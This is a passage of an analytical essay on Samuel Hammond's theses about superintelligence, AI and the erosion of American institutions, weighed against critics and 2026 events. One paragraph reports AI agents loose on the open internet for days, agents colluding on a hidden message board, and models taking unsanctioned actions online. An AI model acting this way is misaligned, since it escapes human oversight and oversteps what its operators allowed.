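His last thesis on the subject, that slow takeoffs eventually become hard, follows from compound growth. If capability doubles every year, the tenth doubling adds 512 times as much as the first. As Hammond expected, no overnight takeoff has occurred, but his view will face a more demanding test when AI can do nearly all AI research.

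### Superintelligence as a choice

In his sixth group of theses, Hammond argues that the general spread of AI is inevitable, but he calls building a unified superintelligence "an ideological goal, not a fait accompli". He attributes the race towards it to two or three American companies that still have considerable freedom to do something else.

Hammond thinks a superintelligence would be dangerous even if its developers solved alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals they intend. Whoever controlled a perfectly obedient superintelligence might be able to defeat the police and the army, which is presumably why he calls its creation "a direct threat to the sovereign". Better alignment could make it a more dependable weapon. He adds that society can use advanced AI to cure diseases and develop fusion power without building a superintelligence.

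Company leaders often reply that a competitor would build superintelligence anyway. Hammond calls "if I didn't, someone else would" one of the "techniques of neutralization", a term from criminology for the excuses people use to set aside their own moral rules. But the reply is not always just an excuse, because a company that stops alone achieves little if stopping would only hand the project to a less careful rival.

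Mowshowitz strongly agreed that the companies had real freedom in 2024 and that superintelligence is dangerous whether or not alignment is hard. He doubted that this freedom would last as competitive pressure grew, or that it would survive the companies' attempts to use it. He thought avoiding superintelligence altogether would be "extremely difficult", but that people still had a lot of control over its form. He agreed that we could cure diseases without superintelligence, but asked, "can we make this choice in practice?"

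Events have strengthened his doubt. Meta set up a superintelligence division in 2025, and that September the head of Alibaba named artificial superintelligence as his company's long-term goal, so the race is no longer confined to two or three American firms. The US government also declares on its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* that the country is in a race for "Super Intelligence" and intends to win, though officials now use the term for AI in general.

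A lab could also arrive at something close to a unified superintelligence without ever deciding to build one. Companies make agents more useful for science by training them to work longer, use more tools and cooperate in larger teams, and each improvement has an ordinary commercial purpose. Hammond's distinction would be more useful to regulators if he had said which abilities separate such agents from a unified superintelligence.

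### Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series "Situational Awareness" in June 2024, shortly after Hammond's theses. It became the best-known argument that superintelligence is close and that the state will take charge of it.

In "From GPT-4 to AGI", the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner extrapolates three trends. The compute used to train leading models had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. Better algorithms had contributed about as much again. The third trend is what he calls "unhobbling", techniques and tools that let a model use abilities it already has, such as working through a problem in steps. He expected the first two trends to multiply "effective compute" about 100,000 times in the four years after GPT-4. At the average rates he gives, they would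 multiply it only 10,000 times, so the larger figure requires unusually fast construction of data centres. He concluded from the three trends that models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

Aschenbrenner also believed that scaling up text prediction would not be enough. Hammond was concerned about how much models can learn from human text, while Aschenbrenner worried about running out of it. Meta had trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens, and a large crawl of the web held only about 30 trillion once duplicates were removed. Like Hammond, he saw RL and self-play as possible ways forward.

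Hammond and Aschenbrenner also agree that only two or three developers will lead, that the security stakes are enormous and that the government is unprepared. In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner warns that the head of a private lab with a superintelligence might be able to overthrow the US government. Hammond has a similar fear for the sovereign.

Hammond and Aschenbrenner draw opposite conclusions from that danger. Hammond doubts that anyone has to build superintelligence, while Aschenbrenner treats its arrival as settled and asks who should command it. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence will bring a decisive military advantage and that the survival of the free world depends on staying ahead of China. If he is right, the United States would be reckless to forgo superintelligence unless China did too. Hammond's theses do not explain how to get China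 to do so.

Aschenbrenner predicted a government project by 2027 or 2028. The labs would more or less voluntarily merge, Congress would spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thought the arrangement might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, and he did not insist on outright nationalisation. He wrote that ordinary regulation might suit slower progress, but not a year in which the situation changes every week. He presented the project mainly as a forecast, though he also called it the only sane option.

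In the theses, Hammond asks the government to test and monitor private labs, not to run them. He had earlier favoured a larger role for the state. In a 2023 article for Politico he called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety, with secure government data centres for the riskiest models, and he discussed the idea in his interview on The Cognitive Revolution that year. He discussed it again with the journalist Robert Wright in *Fasten Your Bot-belts* (August 2026). So he and Aschenbrenner disagree less about whether the state should be involved than about whether it should help to build a superintelligence.

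They disagree most deeply about the state. Aschenbrenner trusts the courts, the constitution and the habits of the armed forces to restrain a government with such power, because they have restrained governments for centuries. Hammond expects little of liberal democracy to survive AI in its present form. If Hammond is right, Aschenbrenner's project would depend on institutions that AI is breaking.

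Mowshowitz also answered Aschenbrenner, in *The Leopold Model Analysis and Reactions*. He agreed most strongly that the labs need better security, which he supported regardless of the rest of the argument. He was highly uncertain whether simply scaling up current methods would lead to AGI.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a retrospective on Philipp Dubach's website with evidence up to May 2026, rates Aschenbrenner's forecasts about computing and energy above those about politics. Commercial deals and looser export controls did not fit the security response he expected. By December 2026 the leading labs were still separate companies. The closest federal counterpart to the merger he forecast is the Genesis Mission, which brings together 15 agencies, industry and the national laboratories for scientific research, according to *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. Aschenbrenner's deadline has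 not passed, but merging the labs would be a sharp change of course.

### Hammond's views in 2026

Hammond has become more specific about machine minds. In the theses, he argued that consciousness might not exist in minds much larger than ours, and that creating artificial minds was more likely to lower the moral status of humans than to raise that of machines. Mowshowitz strongly disagreed with the second claim. In his May 2026 essay, Hammond calls the case for some form of experience in frontier models "quite strong", but he says nobody knows and thinks most kinds of AI are not conscious. In the theses on biology, he compared evolution to the training of a neural network and inferred that people could eventually design almost any organism. Mowshowitz largely accepted those theses.

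His writing on AI safety has also become more concrete. In *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, an August 2026 commentary for FAI, he compares the state of alignment to Goethe's poem about an apprentice who enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. He reports that the agents in the Hugging Face case were on the open internet for six days before anyone noticed. OpenAI's agents had also been colluding on a hidden message board since early May, and the UK AI Security Institute documented ten cases of models taking unsanctioned actions online. But according to Astral Codex Ten, he reserves the word "rogue" for an AI that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control.

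Novaknown's *Trump Made Big Tech's 'Super Intelligence' Pitch Official* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Trump ordered the government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Hammond renamed his own programme on 2 November. In the announcement, he argues that "artificial intelligence" also covers spam filters and chess engines, and that frontier models are already superintelligent "by any commonsense definition". He says they work in large teams for weeks, find software flaws that people had missed for decades, and in an afternoon make mathematical discoveries worthy of a Fields Medal.

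This is consistent with the thesis that superintelligence is avoidable, because that thesis concerned a single unified system. But the new usage makes the old distinction harder to express. Hammond now writes that such systems may soon surpass people in every cognitive domain, and he describes true superintelligence as an urgent matter of "national readiness". In 2024 he stressed that companies could decide not to build it, whereas the announcement is about preparing policymakers for its arrival.

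## Why Hammond expects AI to overturn existing institutions

The theses barely explain why Hammond expects capable AI agents to destabilise most American institutions. He gave his reasons the year before in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), whose title refers to Thomas Hobbes's book on why people need a strong state.

### The costs that shape institutions

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why companies exist if markets work so well. He answered that buying from outsiders has its own costs, because somebody has to find a supplier, haggle over terms and check the work. When those costs are high, hiring and managing employees is cheaper. Hammond applies the same reasoning to governments. A private company that wanted to build a motorway would have to bargain with hundreds of landowners, whereas a state can compel them to sell. If a technology makes searching, bargaining or monitoring much cheaper,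 some of the work that companies and ministries do can move elsewhere.

His best evidence is a study by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso. Railways and telegraph lines reached different parts of the United States at different times between 1817 and 1905, so they could study the effect of politicians becoming better able to monitor distant officials. They found that better monitoring was an important cause of the growth of the federal bureaucracy.

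That finding seems to count against Hammond, who expects AI to weaken liberal governments relative to the rest of society. He gives two reasons why this time would be different. First, legal limits on government may not apply to companies. If AI produced a nearly perfect lie detector, the Fifth Amendment would still let a defendant refuse the test, but an employer could quietly analyse a recording of a worker's face. Second, government adapts more slowly. Companies that fail to adapt go bankrupt and others replace them, but there is only one federal government, and it has to work through procurement rules, civil service protections and judicial review.

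Hammond calls the shift from taxis to Uber and Lyft a regime change in miniature. By his figures, taxis' share of trips in New York fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years, as the two companies replaced exams and licences with ratings and automatic pricing. But the public regulator extended its authority to the new market. New York's taxi commission also licenses Uber's drivers, and the city capped the number of ride-hailing cars in 2018 and then set minimum pay for drivers.

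Hammond sees three ways for a state to respond to AI. It can modernise, as Estonia did after the Soviet Union collapsed. Estonian agencies exchange records through a secure shared system, so parents who register a birth can later get a school place for the child without filling in another form. A state can also use AI to watch everyone, or it can fall behind and lose its functions to private substitutes. Hammond takes the idea of a "narrow corridor" between despotism and anarchy from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In *AGI, governments, and free societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) use it to warn of both a "despotic" and an "absent" Leviathan. This is a sensible way to think about policy, but the theory is difficult to refute because it allows for tyranny, collapse and successful reform.

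The third essay in the series is more specific. It forecasts what would happen if the American government hardly changed:

| Period | Hammond's default forecast |
|---|---|
| 2024–2027 | Most online content is synthetic; AI automates paperwork and compliance; AI-driven malware spreads |
| 2028–2031 | AI matches people at most tasks; many knowledge jobs disappear; AI lobbyists flood Congress with messages |
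| 2032–2035 | Courts and agencies can't keep up; private arbitration and inspection take over much of their work |
| 2036–2039 | General-purpose robots become cheap; many families leave public schools; contractors run more of the government |
| After 2040 | Private cities of varying wealth survive within what is otherwise a failed state |

Hammond called this "informed speculation" and later told Docker that the last part was a little tongue-in-cheek. Still, any test of his view has to account for the dates, because he didn't expect New Deal institutions to crack before the 2030s.

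### Flooded courts and slow agencies

Courts and agencies depend on most people not filing lawsuits or formal complaints, which take time and often a lawyer. In *The Narrow Path*, a 2025 podcast interview by the Center for Humane Technology, Hammond imagined everyone with an AI lawyer in their pocket, able to sue constantly. He compared the result to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone disables a website by sending it more requests than it can handle. People could overload the courts this way even if each of them was only using a legitimate right.

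There are early signs of this. In February 2026 Mowshowitz's *AI #156 Part 2* relayed a report from Anna Bond, an employment lawyer in Britain, that the grievances she received used to be about as long as an email, and that some now run to 30 pages, with much repetition. In the same post Patrick McKenzie, who writes about finance, said that a customer who cites "Reg E", the US rule on errors in electronic payments, costs the bank about $200 in staff time unless it has worked hard to cut that figure. Few customers used to know the phrase, but a chatbot can supply it to anyone. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in 2025 that AI had helped write about 18% of the text in complaints to the US consumer finance regulator by late 2024.

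Mowshowitz isn't very worried, because the recipient can have an AI condense the 30 pages into a paragraph, and judges can redefine how much process each person is due if everybody starts demanding all of it. His answer works best for banks and law firms, which can buy the software right away. A court may need new rules before it can do the same, which is the delay Hammond worries about. But longer complaints could come from the same number of disputes, and none of these examples establishes that courts have slowed down.

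Agencies are adopting AI too. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, counted 1,110 uses of AI at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 571 a year earlier. Uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. But these counts are a poor measure of how much work the projects do, and Hammond said in 2025 that most congressional offices he talked to used ChatGPT in breach of their own guidelines. He also said staff at the health department couldn't share files because its divisions had different systems.

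He may also overestimate how quickly the private sector will move. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as normal technology* that AI spreads slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous. That applies to private hospitals as much as public ones, so in the fields where a gap between business and government would do the most harm, it could be narrower than Hammond thinks.

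All this shows institutions under strain, but regime change in Hammond's sense would require something larger, such as most commercial disputes moving from the courts to AI arbitrators, or consumers relying on private inspectors because public inspections had stopped. Neither had happened by December 2026.

### Why AI for everyone could mean more surveillance

Many supporters of open AI models hope that wide access will protect people from powerful governments. Hammond shares some of their values but thinks wide access could backfire. In the first essay, he imagines that everyone suddenly gets cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes. People could abandon their ideas about privacy, shield themselves with lined walls and lead underwear, or ask the state to inspect everyone's glasses. They could not simply agree to leave the glasses at home, because each person gains by wearing them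 whatever the others do.

Wide access to a dangerous ability makes each person a possible threat to everyone else. Hammond expects misuse to be rare, but misuse by a few people can lead to restrictions on everyone. If one American in a million would use AI to attempt a massacre, that would be about 340 people, and the authorities could not easily tell them from the rest. After 19 hijackers carried out the attacks of September 2001, the government subjected everyone to airport searches and new surveillance powers. Hammond thinks the country overreacted. He cites an estimate that fear of flying led to 1,600 extra road deaths in the following year, and notes that the security measures outlasted the fear.

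Much of the new surveillance could be private. People already accept door cameras, ratings from drivers and comedy clubs that take their phones. Hammond defends some of this because customers can go elsewhere. But he told Docker in their Cognitive Revolution interview that surveillance from below might be even more oppressive than state surveillance, because people would have nobody they could ask to change the rules.

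Mowshowitz agreed with Hammond. If AI gave every small device abilities that the public couldn't tolerate, Mowshowitz expected full surveillance of electronics "at best", and certainly no libertarian paradise. The argument is weaker if defensive tools improve as fast as offensive ones, which is why Hammond wants to speed up defence and delay the release of some capabilities. Hammond saw no danger in an open language model with 70 billion parameters, but questioned the rush to publish a tool that sees through walls using Wi-Fi signals. He didn't want all models closed, because open ones prevent the state or a few companies from monopolising AI. By 2025 he thought some kind of surveillance state was probably inevitable and that the real question was how to limit it.

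### Old laws with new enforcement

Cheap monitoring also changes the effect of laws that have nothing to do with AI. If an offence carries a $200 fine and the police detect it 1% of the time, each offence costs the offender $2 on average. If cameras and software raise the detection rate to 90%, the average cost rises to $180. The law becomes ninety times stricter without a vote by legislators, who would have to cut the fine to about $2.22 to restore the old average.

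Mowshowitz strongly agreed, and added that all sorts of rules depend on friction that AI will remove. Hammond went further in a February 2026 interview with Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, arguing that perfect enforcement of existing laws would be effectively totalitarian.

The calculation is right, but it includes only the penalty. Many people would stop offending if they expected to be caught, which is the purpose of laws against drunk driving and wage theft. The cost of obeying could also fall, at least for rules that mainly require paperwork. *Toward Compliance Zero* (Ohm, 2025) examines how AI could make regulatory compliance much cheaper.

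There is also a tension with Hammond's other forecast. An agency that can't adopt AI won't detect 90% of offences, and in his timeline the regulators of the 2030s can enforce only a small fraction of the law. Both forecasts could come true in different areas of law. A traffic camera can issue fines with little human judgement, whereas a labour inspector has to interview people and weigh their accounts. The result would be strict enforcement for minor, easily measured offences and weak enforcement for complicated ones. Hammond doesn't discuss this combination, but it seems more likely than uniformly strict enforcement.

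### What history can support

Hammond cites the agricultural revolution, the printing press and industrialisation, as well as smaller inventions that had large effects, such as the stirrup and social media before the Arab Spring. Mowshowitz accepts the pattern and adds that past changes in how people think have had similar effects, even when they looked small.

But Hammond chose cases that are famous for their upheavals. The telephone, antibiotics and the shipping container also changed daily life, but no new constitutional order followed them. China printed books for centuries before Gutenberg without a transformation like Europe's. A fair test would list major technologies first and then count how many preceded regime change.

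The timing is also a problem, because Gutenberg was printing in the 1450s and the English Civil War began in 1642. Hammond replies that the war came when printed output was rising sharply, and he links it to the collapse of press censorship, which he dates to 1643. But censorship collapsed in 1641, when Parliament, as part of its struggle with Charles I, abolished the royal court that policed printers. Parliament brought licensing back in 1643. So although the freer press contributed to the political crisis, the crisis had also helped to free the press.

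The stirrup thesis has the weakest evidence for cause and effect. The historian Lynn White argued in 1962 that stirrups let a horseman strike with a lance without falling off. In his account, heavy cavalry was expensive, so Frankish rulers gave warriors land in return for service, and feudalism grew out of this arrangement. Critics soon replied that other peoples had stirrups without becoming feudal, and that there is little evidence that the Franks of the time relied on such cavalry.

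Industrialisation is the strongest case of technology changing institutions. Factories and railways created dangers and forms of unemployment that earlier governments had not faced, and every rich country ended up with regulators and a welfare state. Hammond takes this argument from Cowen, whose paradox of libertarianism is that free markets produced both the wealth and the problems that led to bigger government. The technology made some change likely but did not determine its form. Britain kept its Parliament throughout, Russia had a revolution and Germany went through several regimes, though all three used much the same machines.

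That is enough to support Hammond's thesis that liberal democratic capitalism depends partly on the technology of its time. Mowshowitz agreed, and thought it might have fallen during the twentieth century if events had gone slightly differently. Engelsberg Ideas' *The fragile equilibrium of technology, liberty and power* makes the related argument that technology and liberalism strengthened each other for three centuries and that recent inventions now favour authoritarian rule. History gives much less support for predicting when institutions will change. Past transitions took decades or centuries, and Hammond expects this one to be faster because AI is moving faster than earlier technologies did. That would leave institutions less time to adapt, but no earlier case shows how they behave at that speed.

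### Property, wages and work

Mowshowitz disagreed most with the economic theses. Hammond claims that explosive growth would imply massive violations of property rights. Mowshowitz also warned people not to count on their property for protection, but he thought property rights might become irrelevant without anyone violating them. New York taxi medallions, the permits to operate yellow cabs, illustrate his point. A medallion sold for over $1 million in 2014. Nobody confiscated the medallions, but Uber reduced their price to a fraction of that within a few years.

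Another dispute concerns Baumol's cost disease, which the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. Suppose factory workers become twice as productive and their pay doubles. A nurse can't care for twice as many patients, but the hospital has to raise her pay or she will leave for the factory, so care becomes more expensive even though it hasn't changed. Hammond predicts that AI will make this problem much worse and that governments will turn to AI police, teachers and nurses to avoid the cost.

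Hammond's prediction requires wages to keep rising, which means AI must mostly make workers more valuable. Mowshowitz expects AI mostly to replace them. In that case, hospitals would have no shortage of applicants, and cost disease would not be the reason to use AI nurses. He also expects only a short period in which AI and human police officers are close competitors.

Hammond doubts that mass technological unemployment is possible unless market capitalism collapses. One person's spending is another's income, he told Docker, so if nobody earned anything, nobody could buy what the machines produced. He also expects people to keep paying for things that only other people can provide. More people play chess than ever, although computers play it far better. Mowshowitz replied that unemployment becomes permanent when AI takes both a person's job and the job that would have replaced it, and he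 saw no reason capitalism would have to end first. Mowshowitz's argument is stronger, because the owners of machines can trade with each other, so a market can survive while most people earn little from work.

The figures for 2026 are inconclusive. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter, and the International Business Times reported that 2026 could be the first year below half since records began in 1929. That fits Mowshowitz's view better than Hammond's. But the share was already falling slowly long before ChatGPT, and average pay can rise even as its share of income falls. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier, so the explosive growth that both men were discussing hasn't happened yet.

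### Congress and the gamble on Trump

Hammond thinks adaptation will need "firmware-level" reforms to hiring, procurement and the structure of agencies, and a Congress more productive than any since Franklin Roosevelt's. Mowshowitz thought the list of reforms understated what was coming, but he disagreed about Congress. He wrote that it can't keep up, and that its low output has also protected the country from some of what happened under Roosevelt. He wanted it to get a few big things right and let the rest of the government react. Hammond thought the extra checks in Biden's rules for AI in federal agencies raised the risk of systemic failure, while Mowshowitz thought failure was inevitable without any such rules.

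If Congress can't reform the state, the president becomes more important, and this is the background to Hammond's thesis on the 2024 election. The logic is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the outcome follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and anything above zero counts as success. A high-variance candidate doubles the standard deviation, which measures the spread of outcomes, from 1 to 2:

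| Average outcome | Chance of success, standard deviation 1 | Chance of success, standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (pessimist) | 16% | 31% |
| +1 (optimist) | 84% | 69% |

By this calculation, only the pessimist should gamble, but it assumes that the two candidates have the same average and that all failures are equally bad. If the risky candidate also lowers the pessimist's average from −1 to −2, the chance of success drops back to 16% and the gamble gains nothing. Even if the average stays at −1, the gamble raises the chance of an extreme failure, below −3, from about 2% to 16%.

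Labenz disputed both assumptions in their 2024 debate. He expected Trump to lower the average, mainly by escalating the rivalry with China, and feared that Trump might prevent small conflicts while creating the conditions for a very large one. Hammond answered that Republicans act on ideas, whereas Democrats have to satisfy a coalition of interest groups, so only Republicans could attempt an unusual reform. His example was Operation Warp Speed, the first Trump administration's programme to accelerate Covid vaccines. Labenz gave Trump credit for the programme but didn't think Hammond's description fit the Republican Party. The podcast episode *Sam Hammond on getting government ready for AI* (2025), released on the day of Trump's second inauguration, introduced Hammond as a Trump supporter.

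Hammond was right about variance. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its more powerful chips to China, and in November 2026 his administration restricted Chinese companies' use of such chips in foreign data centres. The Associated Press reported that he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" in September 2026, and he announced an AI task force three weeks later. In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails. Bloomberg reported that by 19 November he was telling foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

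The effect on state capacity is also mixed. Hammond had thought that real reform would take something like the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the team that Elon Musk led in early 2025 to cut spending and modernise federal computer systems. A few months later he called it "a huge mixed bag" and "a bull in the china shop", though he still thought the idea had been right and credited it with useful but little-noticed repairs. The Pentagon uses AI widely, but it has declared the leading American developer Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. An appeals court upheld that decision in September 2026, a month after another federal court found that a parallel decision was unconstitutional retaliation.

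Labenz's objection was about the average outcome, and two years of one presidency can't settle it. A good gamble can turn out badly, and nobody can observe how a Harris administration would have handled the same two years.
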